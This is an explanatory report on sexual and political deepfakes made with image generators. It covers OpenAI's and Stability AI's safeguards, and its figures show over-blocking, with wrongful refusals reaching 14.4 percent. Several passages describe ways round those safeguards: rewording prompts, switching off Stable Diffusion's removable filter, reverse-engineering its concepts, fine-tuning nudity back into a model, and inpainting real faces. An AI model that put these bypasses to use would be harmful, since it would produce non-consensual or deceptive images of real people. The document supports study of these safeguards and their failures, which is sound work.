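# Sexual and political deepfakes of real people from the first AI image generators

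## What image generators are and where a safeguard can sit

A deepfake is a synthetic picture, video or recording that shows an identifiable real person doing or saying something they never did. In early 2018, making one required hundreds of photos of the target's face, a video to put the face into, some skill with software and several hours of computing. By late 2022, it required only a typed sentence, because text-to-image models could produce a picture from a written description (the prompt). OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Midjourney reached the public in 2022, and Microsoft Designer followed soon after. People used them for illustration, advertising and jokes, but some also made sexual pictures of celebrities and of people they knew, and invented scenes with politicians.

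The older technique swapped faces. Samantha Cole, the editor at the technology site Motherboard who first reported on it, said in an interview carried by KQED that users trained a program on many pictures of one person's face and on the video they wanted to alter, and got a result "after a few hours". *FakeTracer* (2023), a paper on catching such fakes, traces the word "deepfake" to a Reddit account of 2017 and describes the usual design. One network, the encoder, reduces any face to its expression and orientation. Two other networks, the decoders, each learn to rebuild one person's face from that reduced form. When the actor's face is passed through the encoder and then the target's decoder, the target's face appears with the actor's expression.

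The New York Times article excerpted in USC ICT's *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too* (2018), whose writer had tried the early face-swapping tools, calls the process "relatively easy". But the user still had to find a suitable video and could change little in it besides the face. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's online safety regulator, rates these older tools as technically complex. The newer generators require only basic technical literacy and can invent the whole scene.

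### How a diffusion model makes a picture

DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are all diffusion models (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, *Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025). A diffusion model learns a single task, removing noise from images. During training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a captioned photo and has a neural network estimate that noise. It then adjusts the network to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of photos and at every noise level, from light grain to pure static. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static and has the network remove a little noise at a time until an image is left.

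Early versions did this on every pixel, which was slow and expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, put the training of the most powerful models at 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single high-end graphics card. Their remedy was to compress each photo first into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent representation, and to do all the noising and denoising there. A decoder turns the finished grid back into a picture. Training minimises

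$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the compressed photo with noise added, $t$ marks how much noise, $\epsilon$ is the noise itself, $y$ is the caption, $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the caption turned into numbers, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. In words: the average squared error of the noise estimate, given the caption.

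Text can steer the result because the caption is part of that formula. At every denoising step, a mechanism called cross-attention computes how strongly each word of the prompt bears on each part of the grid, and adjusts that part accordingly. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on improving this mechanism, displays these weights as maps, which show the word "cat" becoming linked to the region where a cat is forming. Because each run starts from fresh random noise, the same prompt gives a different picture every time. This matters when platforms try to recognise forbidden images by comparing them with known ones.

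### How a real face gets into the picture

Generators can draw famous people because the web is full of captioned photos of them. The first versions of Stable Diffusion learned from 2.3 billion image-caption pairs gathered online, and captions on press photos normally name the subject. The network learns what a senator looks like the same way it learns what a bridge looks like. Willison (2022) built a searchable database of 12 million of those image records, which Andy Baio then used to study the celebrities and artists named in them.

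In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images of a person Stable Diffusion needs to produce a recognisable likeness. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they estimated how often each person appeared in the training data, generated 1,000 pictures of each, and used face-recognition software to measure how closely the pictures matched the real person. Likeness stayed near zero for people who rarely appeared in that data, then jumped at a threshold. For versions 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold was about 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians; for version 2.1, it was 527 and 369. Politicians needed fewer images, probably because more of their photos show them alone.

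These figures are estimates because Verma and colleagues compared different people within already trained models. Retraining a model with more and more photos of one person would have cost millions of dollars. Still, when 15 volunteers rated pictures of 40 celebrities, their judgements agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5 percent of the time.

A threshold in the hundreds should protect most private people from a prompt that only names them, but not from a user who has their photo. That user can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of new pictures. LoRA, which needs relatively little computing power, has become the standard method for this. The user can also change part of an existing photo through inpainting. The user marks a region, and the program blanks it out and fills it by denoising, guided by the prompt and the rest of the photo, so that light,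 skin tone and perspective tend to match. Inpainting has ordinary uses, such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture or repairing medical scans, which *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) surveys. But because it leaves the real face in place and generates only the rest, it works even if the model was never trained on pictures of that person.

### Two different harms

The same image generators can produce sexual and political deepfakes, but the two do harm in different ways. A fake picture of a politician does harm mainly if people believe it, so a convincing correction removes much of the harm. Some remains, because people used to fakes may also start to doubt genuine pictures. Ofcom classes such pictures as deepfakes that "disinform", which are meant for a large audience and may lose their effect once the election or crisis has passed.

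A sexual deepfake is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It can harm its subject even when every viewer knows it is false, as in Ofcom's example of a female candidate whose reputation, well-being and sexual autonomy suffer. The audience can be tiny, or only the victim if the maker's aim is blackmail. In Ofcom's June 2024 poll, 49 percent of respondents aged 16 and over who thought they had recently seen a deepfake said it involved a politician or political event. Only 14 percent of the adults among them reported a sexual one. Yet Ofcom concludes from other studies, which it admits are limited, that intimate fakes are among the most common kinds shared online. Their small audiences may help explain the difference.

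The best-known interview evidence on victims is *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020). Between November 2017 and July 2018, they interviewed 75 people, 25 each in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, whose nude or sexual images someone had taken, made, shared or threatened to share without consent. Sixty-seven were women. The paper groups the harms under five headings: social rupture (a break that divided life into before and after), constancy, existential threat, isolation and constrained liberty. Constancy meant that the abuse never finished, because any image might resurface. "There is no end to it, there is no stop," one woman said. Many withdrew from friends and left social media, and several described repeatedly searching pornography sites for their own pictures.

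The interviews are limited evidence about deepfakes. Only "a very small number" of the 75 people interviewed had been victims of digitally altered images, and the interviews predate text-to-image models by four years. McGlynn and colleagues found that the form of the abuse did not determine how bad the harm was, but with so few altered images in the sample, this is weak support for claims about fakes. A better reason to extend the findings to deepfakes is that several of the harms they describe, such as fear that a picture will reappear or that a colleague has seen it, are much the same whether the picture is real or fake.

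### Four places for a safeguard

A company can intervene when it chooses the training data, when a prompt arrives, when the image is finished, or when somebody posts it.

Before training, developers can inspect every picture and caption the model will learn from and remove sexual images, photos of public figures, or both. If Verma and colleagues are right, developers would not need to remove every photo of a politician, only enough to stay below the threshold. A 2024 report on synthetic content by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the limits of such filtering. Automatic classifiers make mistakes, and across billions of files the mistakes add up. The makers of LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion 2.1, tried to filter out sexual and harmful material, but investigators still found real child sexual abuse images in it. Stricter filtering can also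 make the model worse at harmless pictures. Removing sexual images of a particular person does not solve the problem either, because a model can combine a face from clothed photos with nudity learned from images of other people.

When a user submits a prompt, the company sees the words, any attached photo, and the account behind the request. The simplest check is a blocklist, a list of words or names that trigger a refusal. A trained classifier can assess the whole sentence. Either will stop a user who asks plainly for a nude picture of a named actress, but many words have both innocent and sexual meanings, and people rephrase until something gets through. The company also can't tell from a prompt whether the person in an attached photo consented, or whether someone who wants a picture of a president plans a cartoon or a hoax. Banning all politicians' names blocks both. Refusing harmless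 requests is called over-blocking, and it is a real drawback here because political satire is an old and legitimate use of pictures.

An output filter inspects the finished image and withholds it if it looks forbidden. It can catch nudity however the user worded the request. NIST expects such filters to do best on clear and evident nudity, which leaves out much that is sexual and humiliating without being explicit. Political fakes also give these filters little to detect. A fake picture of a candidate shaking hands with a criminal shows two clothed men and a handshake, and nothing in the image indicates that the meeting never took place.

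The last place a safeguard can sit is the platform where the image is posted. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, divide the traditional production of a sexual deepfake into getting a tool, getting photos of the target, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. A social network normally sees only the posting. It has no access to the prompt and often can't identify the tool, but it can see the caption, the account and how fast the image spreads, and the person depicted can contact it. It is therefore the only place where evidence about consent regularly appears, although by then people may have copied the image many times.

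Once a victim has reported a picture, platforms can store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and block later uploads that match. Perceptual hashes still match after moderate compression or colour changes, but they cannot match a newly generated image of the same person, and generators can produce an unlimited number of these. Platforms can also label synthetic pictures, helped by watermarks or provenance data (a record of a file's origin) that the generator attached. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) is about such measures. Labels suit political deepfakes, which do harm when people believe them. They do little for sexual images, and NIST states that victims experience harm and humiliation whether or not the picture is labelled.

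### Hosted and open-weight generators

Whether a company can use all four places depends on where the model runs. A hosted generator runs on its maker's computers, and users reach it through a website or app. The company chose the training data, and every prompt and finished image passes through its systems. It can therefore refuse prompts, withhold images, update its filters overnight and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Only the platform is usually outside its control.

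An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download. Its developer chooses the training data but has effectively no control over the model after release. The prompt filter and the output filter are separate programs wrapped around the model, so a user who runs everything on a home computer can leave them out. Stable Diffusion, for instance, came with an output filter based on CLIP, a model that compares images with text, but users could switch it off. Careful selection of training data still has an effect after the model is downloaded because it shaped the weights themselves, though users can undo some of this effect by fine-tuning the model on the material the developer removed.

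A company that hosts a generator can enforce rules, but it may enforce them badly. Ofcom notes that some sites in the deepfake trade run on closed models whose safeguards people have bypassed. Open-weight models also differ in how much they are to blame. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee and Casper, 2025) attributes the wave of AI-made intimate imagery after 2022 principally to a small number of models that combined open weights with pornography in the training data and insufficient safeguards. Developers chose the training data and safeguards while building these models, before anyone had downloaded them.

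## OpenAI's limits on pictures of real people, from DALL-E 2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI has always hosted its own image generators and has put safeguards on the training data, the prompts and the finished pictures. In 2022 its rules on real people were the strictest among the well-known generators. That April it opened DALL-E 2 to a limited number of trusted users and published a system card, a document that sets out a model's risks and the company's measures against them. Those measures did not cover every risk. A news report collected by the AI Incident Database quotes the card's warning that merely demonstrating the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in it. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), the first users had created more than 3 million images by 18 May, and the company was about to admit up to 1,000 new people a week.

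### Sexual images in the training data

DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. In a 2022 post, OpenAI explained how its staff removed graphic sexual and violent pictures before training. They defined each category, collected a few hundred examples that did and didn't fit it, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled more pictures to correct the classifier's mistakes. To reduce false alarms, they checked pictures it had flagged. To reduce misses, they found forbidden pictures it tended to miss, searched the whole collection for similar ones and labelled those too.

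OpenAI set the final threshold to catch almost every picture that broke its rules and accepted many false alarms, because it is far easier to add something to a finished model than to remove it. The filters removed about 5 percent of the data, and most of those pictures broke no rule.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, one of its earlier generators, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally made less explicit pictures for explicit requests, though OpenAI gave no figure. Unexpectedly, it also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered copy drew mostly men. The filters had cut how often the word "woman" appeared in the captions by 14 percent, and "man" by 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that the internet shows women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

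The remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more. Another classifier looked at pictures drawn equally from the full and the filtered data and estimated which set each one came from. A picture $x$ then received the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{full} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gave a picture a 0.8 chance of coming from the full set, its weight was 0.8/0.2 = 4, so training counted the model's error on that picture four times. This brought the kinds of pictures that the filters had thinned out back to roughly their old share, while the sexual pictures stayed excluded. The changes for "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1 percent.

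OpenAI described no comparable filter for photos of public figures. It removed near-duplicate images, almost a quarter of the data, after finding that earlier models sometimes reproduced a training picture exactly. This had happened with fewer than 1 percent of 50,000 test prompts, and it no longer happened after the removal. A model trained this way can still learn a famous face from many different photos.

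### Faces and famous names

OpenAI therefore had to block pictures of real people when users asked for them. At first, DALL-E 2 rejected only requests for prominent political figures, and users could not share any realistic faces on social media. In June 2022, the company announced in a user forum post, *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, that DALL-E would now reject attempts to depict any public figure, including celebrities, and any uploaded image with a realistic face. In return, Vice reported, users could share realistic faces of people who do not exist.

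Forum users replied with objections that would return for years. One approved of the ban but asked whether it covered Napoleon and Elvis. Users also complained that pictures of people have many harmless uses, and one predicted that competitors would soon undercut this kind of caution. In July, OpenAI said that the new restrictions, along with better filters and monitoring by software and people, had made it confident enough to invite more users.

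The ban on uploading faces lasted about three months. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (20 September 2022) reported that OpenAI had lifted it, citing "new detection and response techniques" against misuse. For private people, this mattered more than the rule on celebrities, because uploading a photo lets someone edit a face that the model never learned. Private people's protection then depended on filters that could recognise a sexual or deceptive edit.

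### Refusing, rewriting and inspecting in DALL-E 3

DALL-E 3 followed in October 2023. OpenAI kept the ban on public figures but changed how it was enforced, because users now typed their requests to ChatGPT, which wrote the prompt for the image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the new process. ChatGPT could refuse a request outright. Classifiers and blocklists screened the text, and ChatGPT rewrote what remained, replacing a public figure's name with a general description. A request that named a basketball star might reach the generator as one for "a professional basketball player". More classifiers then checked the finished picture.

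That inspection was necessary because a trial version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew famous people whom the prompt did not name. OpenAI counted about 3,500 pictures of public figures, or just under 2.6 percent, among the results of more than 100,000 requests from early users.

OpenAI then tested the safeguards in two ways. It had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for public figures, who appeared in 2.5 percent of the trial version's pictures and none of the release version's. The harder test used 500 prompts from early users that were especially likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of these and the image system another 29.0 percent. About 0.7 percent produced a public figure, and the rest gave pictures without one. This was a good result, but the early users had written their prompts before the company added these safeguards, so they were not trying to get round them. Outside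 testers who did try during development obtained pictures of recognisable public figures without naming them.

OpenAI narrowed its filters on sexual training data to graphic material, which gave it more data and reduced the bias against drawing women. It also built a new classifier to check every finished picture for sexual content. The classifier had trouble with pictures in which only a small area was sexual, so staff made training examples by pasting a piece of a sexual picture over a fifth of a harmless one. They pasted harmless pieces into other pictures in the same way, so that the classifier would not simply learn to spot the pasting.

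On a set of 64 difficult pictures, the original classifier caught one. The best version, which also looked at three sections of each picture separately, caught 50. The other 14 still got past this last check before the user. On another test set, the false alarm rate fell from 22.3 to 10.4 percent. All these results come from OpenAI's own tests. Microsoft offered the same image generator through its own products, including Designer.

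### Counting refusals in the 2024 election

OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for DALL-E pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the US election of November 2024. The number is good evidence that people wanted such pictures and that the rule was being enforced. It is weak evidence of how much deception the rule prevented, because OpenAI did not count the requests that succeeded, repeated attempts by one user may have been counted separately, and many of these people probably wanted a joke. Outside evidence supports the claim that the ban worked on plain requests. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tested four generators in March 2024, ChatGPT Plus blocked every request for a picture of a candidate, as 21st Century Chronicle reported.

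Counting refusals also misses the many requests from which OpenAI removed a politician's name. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts. They sent all of them to DALL-E 3 every week for 18 weeks, through OpenAI's interface for programmers. OpenAI blocked 17 percent of the 7,200 requests and rewrote the rest. Only 1 percent of the rewritten requests still contained a politician's name, mostly because the rewriting had kept "Vance" as a first name. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail, for example, became one for an unnamed "Caucasian male politician".

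Greene and colleagues examined the wording of prompts, not the faces in the pictures, so their study can't show how often the pictures resembled real people anyway. They also found that the same prompt could pass one week and fail the next. Only one of the 400 prompts was blocked by OpenAI in every week of the study.

Even a perfect ban would have covered only OpenAI's own generator. The Decoder thought the refusals had a limited effect because people could turn to less restricted tools and Trump was using AI-made pictures in his own campaign.

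### From a ban to an opt-out

OpenAI dropped the ban on 25 March 2025, when it gave ChatGPT a new image generator built into the language model GPT-4o. The generator is autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, each depending on those before it, instead of removing noise. Under OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could make pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out. The company still tried to block erotic pictures of them, some violent and hateful ones, and realistic pictures of public figures who were minors. Willison called the policy "much more permissive" than DALL-E's.

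OpenAI justified the change by citing the educational, historical, satirical and political uses it would allow. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended it more fully in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create, and that people should not have to justify everyday pleasures such as memes against "hypothetical worst-case scenarios". The ban had also required the company to judge who was "important enough" to need protection. An opt-out list would let anyone the models could depict decide for themselves. Jang added that OpenAI now had more precise technical controls, and expected some people to see the new policy as lowering safety standards.

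BGR asked where the opt-out list was and why OpenAI had not announced it before the launch. Its writer also rejected the argument that satire justified realistic fakes, because cartoonists had always managed without them and their readers could tell they were looking at a cartoon. In April, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted a flood of pictures of public figures and suggested that politicians had either decided against opting out or did not know that they could.

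The second possibility is the main weakness of an opt-out, which treats silence as consent. A list also seems unlikely to help a private person whose picture is uploaded by someone else. Meta faced the same objection in July 2026, when it let people put any adult with a public Instagram account into AI pictures without notifying the account holder, unless the account holder had opted out. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) quotes the campaign group Public Citizen calling this an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta withdrew the feature after the uproar, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*.

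OpenAI did keep strict filters on sexual content. On 364 erotic test prompts from human testers, the full system let through forbidden pictures at a rate of 2.1 percent and wrongly refused permitted requests at a rate of 11.6 percent. In a wider test of all kinds of content by human red teamers, adding ChatGPT's own refusals to the other filters reduced the rate of forbidden pictures let through from 4.5 to 2.9 percent but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. Greater caution therefore did block more permitted requests, so over-blocking was a real problem and not just an excuse for a looser policy.

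However, these scores measure compliance with OpenAI's rules, which had changed. A realistic picture of a president in an invented scene counted as a failure for DALL-E 3 but could be a correct result for the new generator.

### Consent in Sora

OpenAI chose the opposite default for video. It had already restricted likenesses and uploaded faces when it launched its video generator Sora in December 2024. When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, users could not make videos of public figures from a text prompt, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). The company also tried to block videos of all other real people, except users who had agreed through a feature called cameo, which let them control how their likeness was used.

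Classifiers then checked for nudity in videos of people who had agreed to appear, since those people had not necessarily agreed to appear naked. In tests with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, the filters missed 1.6 percent of sexual videos that used a real person's likeness and about 4 percent of those that did not.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's rules let ChatGPT users make still pictures of a senator who had never heard of the opt-out list, but Sora users needed the senator's permission to make a video. A realistic video may well deceive more people than a picture does, which is a reasonable argument for a stricter rule on video. But the difference was a matter of policy rather than technical ability, because OpenAI used much the same kinds of filters for both, and DALL-E 3 had shown that the company could keep most public figures out of still pictures.

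### The rules and the filters in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, warn users that they may lose access if they break the rules or circumvent the safeguards. Earlier that year, in the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September, the company wrote that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people violate its policies. It did not restore the general ban on public figures or mention the opt-out in either card. Presumably a harmless picture of a senator is still allowed and a deceptive one is not, but OpenAI did not explain where it draws the line.

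The April card has the clearest measurement of what each layer contributes. OpenAI used prompts designed to break its rules and obtained 3,112 pictures, of which an automated grader judged 685 forbidden. The check on prompts would have caught 77.2 percent of the 685, and the check on images 87.3 percent. Together they would have caught 96.1 percent and missed 27 pictures. If the two checks had failed independently, they would have missed about 20, so their failures overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. These results are decent evidence for using several layers.

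Images 2.5 still produced a forbidden picture for 0.52 percent of the sexual test prompts, down from 2.07 percent with Images 2.0, although OpenAI noted that none of its improvements on this measure was statistically significant. The test prompts are much more adversarial than ordinary use, so the rate can't be applied directly to all traffic. But *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that users were making more than 3 billion images a week by then, so a failure rate of even one in a million would mean 3,000 forbidden pictures every week. A researcher who had reviewed several developers' technical measures against fake nudes told Lawfare in 2026 that "we really don't have reliable means of doing that right now".

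The failure rate for political pictures in the same test was even lower, at 0.35 percent, although OpenAI's filters blocked only 9.2 percent of the political prompts, compared with 89.1 percent of the sexual ones. The rate was low mainly because the grader accepted the pictures from another 90.4 percent of the political prompts. In October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that OpenAI's new generator had produced pictures supporting false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80 percent of cases. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had tested DALL-E with 20 false stories some years earlier and got such pictures for two of them.

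NewsGuard used different prompts in its two tests, so the 10 and 80 percent results are only roughly comparable. The 80 percent and 0.35 percent figures differ because NewsGuard counted pictures that spread a falsehood about a candidate, while OpenAI counted pictures that broke its own policy. OpenAI could refuse many more of these requests, as it did with DALL-E 3, if it were willing to refuse satirists as well.

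## Stable Diffusion and its removable safety filter

In August 2022, Stability AI, a start-up run by the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, let anyone download Stable Diffusion, an image generator comparable in quality to DALL-E 2, which OpenAI kept under its own control. The download included an output filter to block sexual images, but users could remove it. Stability AI later filtered the training data as well, and academic researchers looked for ways to remove a trained model's ability to generate nudity.

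### The leak, the release and Reddit's bans

Stability AI planned to release the model in stages. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, dated 10 August 2022, offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and promised a public release soon. More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million pictures a day. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and took a few seconds per picture. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers received the code, and pointed out that the model had none of DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures.

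The model had learned those figures from LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion captioned pictures. The non-profit group LAION had built it from Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of a large part of the web. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, counted nearly 155 million pictures from Pinterest and 140 million from the shopping platform Shopify. Much of the training used a subset called LAION-Aesthetics. A program had chosen these pictures by predicting how beautiful people would find them, regardless of who was in them or what they were wearing. 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion’s AI* reported that Donald Trump was among the most frequent names in the sample of 12 million images that Andy Baio and Simon Willison searched. LAION-5B also contained sexual pictures, so the model could learn famous faces and naked bodies from the same source.

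The version released to researchers soon leaked. The AI Incident Database records that someone posted it on the anonymous message board 4chan, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The entry gives the date as 17 August but relies on a single news article, so the exact day is uncertain. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, also place the leak a few days before the public release. In their view, it made the application procedure almost pointless.

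Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) traced the history of the code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that the developers had added the filter only three days before the public release. If the model leaked on 17 August, people on 4chan had it before the filter existed.

The public release followed on 22 August. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described two safeguards. One was a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use and had to accompany every copy. The other was the filter, which was on by default and was meant to remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user". Users could "readily" adjust its settings. Such a filter would suit users who don't want to be surprised by nudity, but it offers little protection to a woman when the user is a stranger who wants a nude picture with her face in it.

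Two days later, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with Stable Diffusion, according to *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (Baio, 2022). Reddit cited its rule against non-consensual intimate media, and Baio presumed that the reason was an influx of fake nudes of famous actresses and singers. The ban could only remove a place to post the pictures. One of the banned forums was called Unstable Diffusion, and by November a group of that name was active on the chat service Discord.

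Reddit was also becoming stricter in general. Gizmodo reported that, after a policy change, the site removed 473 percent more forums and banned 244 percent more accounts for sharing intimate images without consent. Reddit credited the new policy and better detection. The number of posts and comments it deleted fell slightly, from more than 187,000 in 2021 to just under 174,000 in 2022. These figures don't separate images made with generators from other kinds.

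Mostaque had defended open release in an interview shortly beforehand, which Baio quotes. He said that the benefits would far outweigh the harm, that OpenAI's precautions were "paternalistic", and that such models were "coming one way or another". Casper and colleagues agreed that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". A comparable model that anyone could download had come out less than five months after DALL-E 2, and they argued that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to prepare. They also blamed OpenAI, because its DALL-E 2 paper had proved that such a system was possible and explained much of how to build one.

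Their point about timing is stronger. Even if someone else would have released a similar model within a year, that does not explain why Stability AI left only twelve days between the two stages of its own release.

### How the filter judges a picture

The filter checks the finished picture, not the prompt. It was undocumented, so Rando and colleagues worked out its design from the public code. It depends on OpenAI's CLIP model, which turns any picture or phrase into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in space. CLIP was trained to give a picture and a fitting caption arrows that point in similar directions, so the embedding of a word for nudity should point roughly the same way as the embeddings of nude pictures.

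The developers stored the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. When Stable Diffusion has made a picture, CLIP turns it into an embedding $u$, and the filter calculates the cosine similarity between $u$ and each stored embedding $v_i$:

$$\cos(u, v_i) = \frac{u \cdot v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the two arrows' lengths makes the similarity depend only on their directions. A similarity of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. The copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models for download, gets the same result by first scaling every embedding to length 1.

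Each concept has its own threshold, $t_i$. The filter blacks out the picture if, for any one of the 17 concepts,

$$\cos(u, v_i) > t_i - a$$

The filter first compares the picture with three "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. If the picture is close enough to one of them, $a$ rises from its usual value of zero to a small positive number, and all 17 thresholds drop. So if a picture seems to show a child, the filter withholds it at a weaker resemblance to a sexual concept.

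As an example with invented numbers, suppose each embedding had two numbers instead of hundreds, with (3, 4) for the picture and (4, 3) for a forbidden concept. The top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each arrow has length 5, so the bottom is 25 and the similarity is 0.96. With a threshold of 0.97, the user gets the picture. If the same picture is also close to a special care concept and $a$ rises to 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.95 and the user gets a black square.

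A developer could make the filter stricter by raising $a$ for every picture. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) explains that the filter would then block more harmless images.

### What the filter blocked

The code contained the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. According to the model card for version 1.4, in a copy at the hosting company DeepInfra, the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. When Rando and colleagues contacted them, the developers said instead that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues still recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and the other two almost exactly, by running a long list of candidate words through CLIP and comparing the results with the stored embeddings.

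All 17 concepts that the filter blocked were sexual. It did not block violent images, and Stable Diffusion placed no restriction on realistic pictures of real people. Rando and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of well-known people in absurd situations, at a time when OpenAI prohibited such pictures. A user therefore did not need to remove any technical safeguard to make political deepfakes with the first version of Stable Diffusion.

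The filter did block some pictures of one politician by accident. Rando and colleagues asked 15 times for a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of the results, although they were not sexually explicit. When the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to the concept "NSFW" (not safe for work, the usual label for sexual material online). The test was small, but the difference is unlikely to be chance.

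The filter flagged some abstract images too, and its false alarms were common enough that researchers measuring nudity in Stable Diffusion's output used a separate detector. The filter also missed many explicit images.

Rando and colleagues thought the secrecy had mainly hurt well-meaning developers. Someone building a drawing app for children could not learn from any manual that the filter allowed gore, and so had no reason to add a second filter. They recommended that companies publish their safeguards and the known failures, give outsiders a contact for reporting new ones, and take longer over staged releases.

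Anyone who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computer could switch the filter off, a larger problem that better documentation would not have solved. On a website, the operator decided whether to filter images. When Hugging Face opened a public page for Stable Diffusion in September 2022, it built in automatic filtering, and visitors had no access to the code. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, a later review by a group that rates technology for families, still counted removal of the filter as a serious risk after an update in July 2023, because the open release let anyone build a new application without the protections.

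### Version 2.0 and the missing people

Rando and colleagues expected that carefully selecting the training data would prevent more misuse than any output filter. Stability AI tried this for version 2.0 in November 2022, using a classifier made by LAION to remove adult content from the training pictures, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*.

The classifier estimates the probability that a picture is unsafe. The model card on Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page gives the cutoff as 0.1 and calls it conservative. At that setting, Stability AI would discard a picture even if the classifier gave it an 80 percent chance of being harmless.

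Celebrities also became harder to draw, though for a different reason. Version 1 had turned prompts into numbers with OpenAI's text encoder, CLIP, while version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own data. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," Mostaque wrote, as The Decoder reported. If the text encoder has barely learned a name, its numbers carry little information about the person, and the generator can't connect the name with a face that may have appeared many times in its training images. The estimates by Verma and colleagues fit this account, since version 2.1 needed more training images of a celebrity than the earlier versions did.

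The change made a named celebrity somewhat harder to depict, apparently as a side effect. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI also wanted to avoid lawsuits, which Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss.

Many angry users accused Stability AI of censorship, as others had accused OpenAI and Midjourney before. Unstable Diffusion announced plans to raise money for models without restrictions, and one of its moderators argued that an artist's brush "is not blocked from drawing anything". Mostaque replied on Discord that "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" because users could combine the two. He said no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model with both.

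That is a good argument for removing sexual pictures from an open model, and the comparison with a brush doesn't answer it, because a brush doesn't help someone who can't paint. But Mostaque's argument was about children, and it would have allowed a model trained on pornography and on pictures of adults, including famous people. He also reassured critics that they could restore sexual content through fine-tuning, and compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base to which users add their own toppings. That option removes much of the protection for adult victims of deepfakes.

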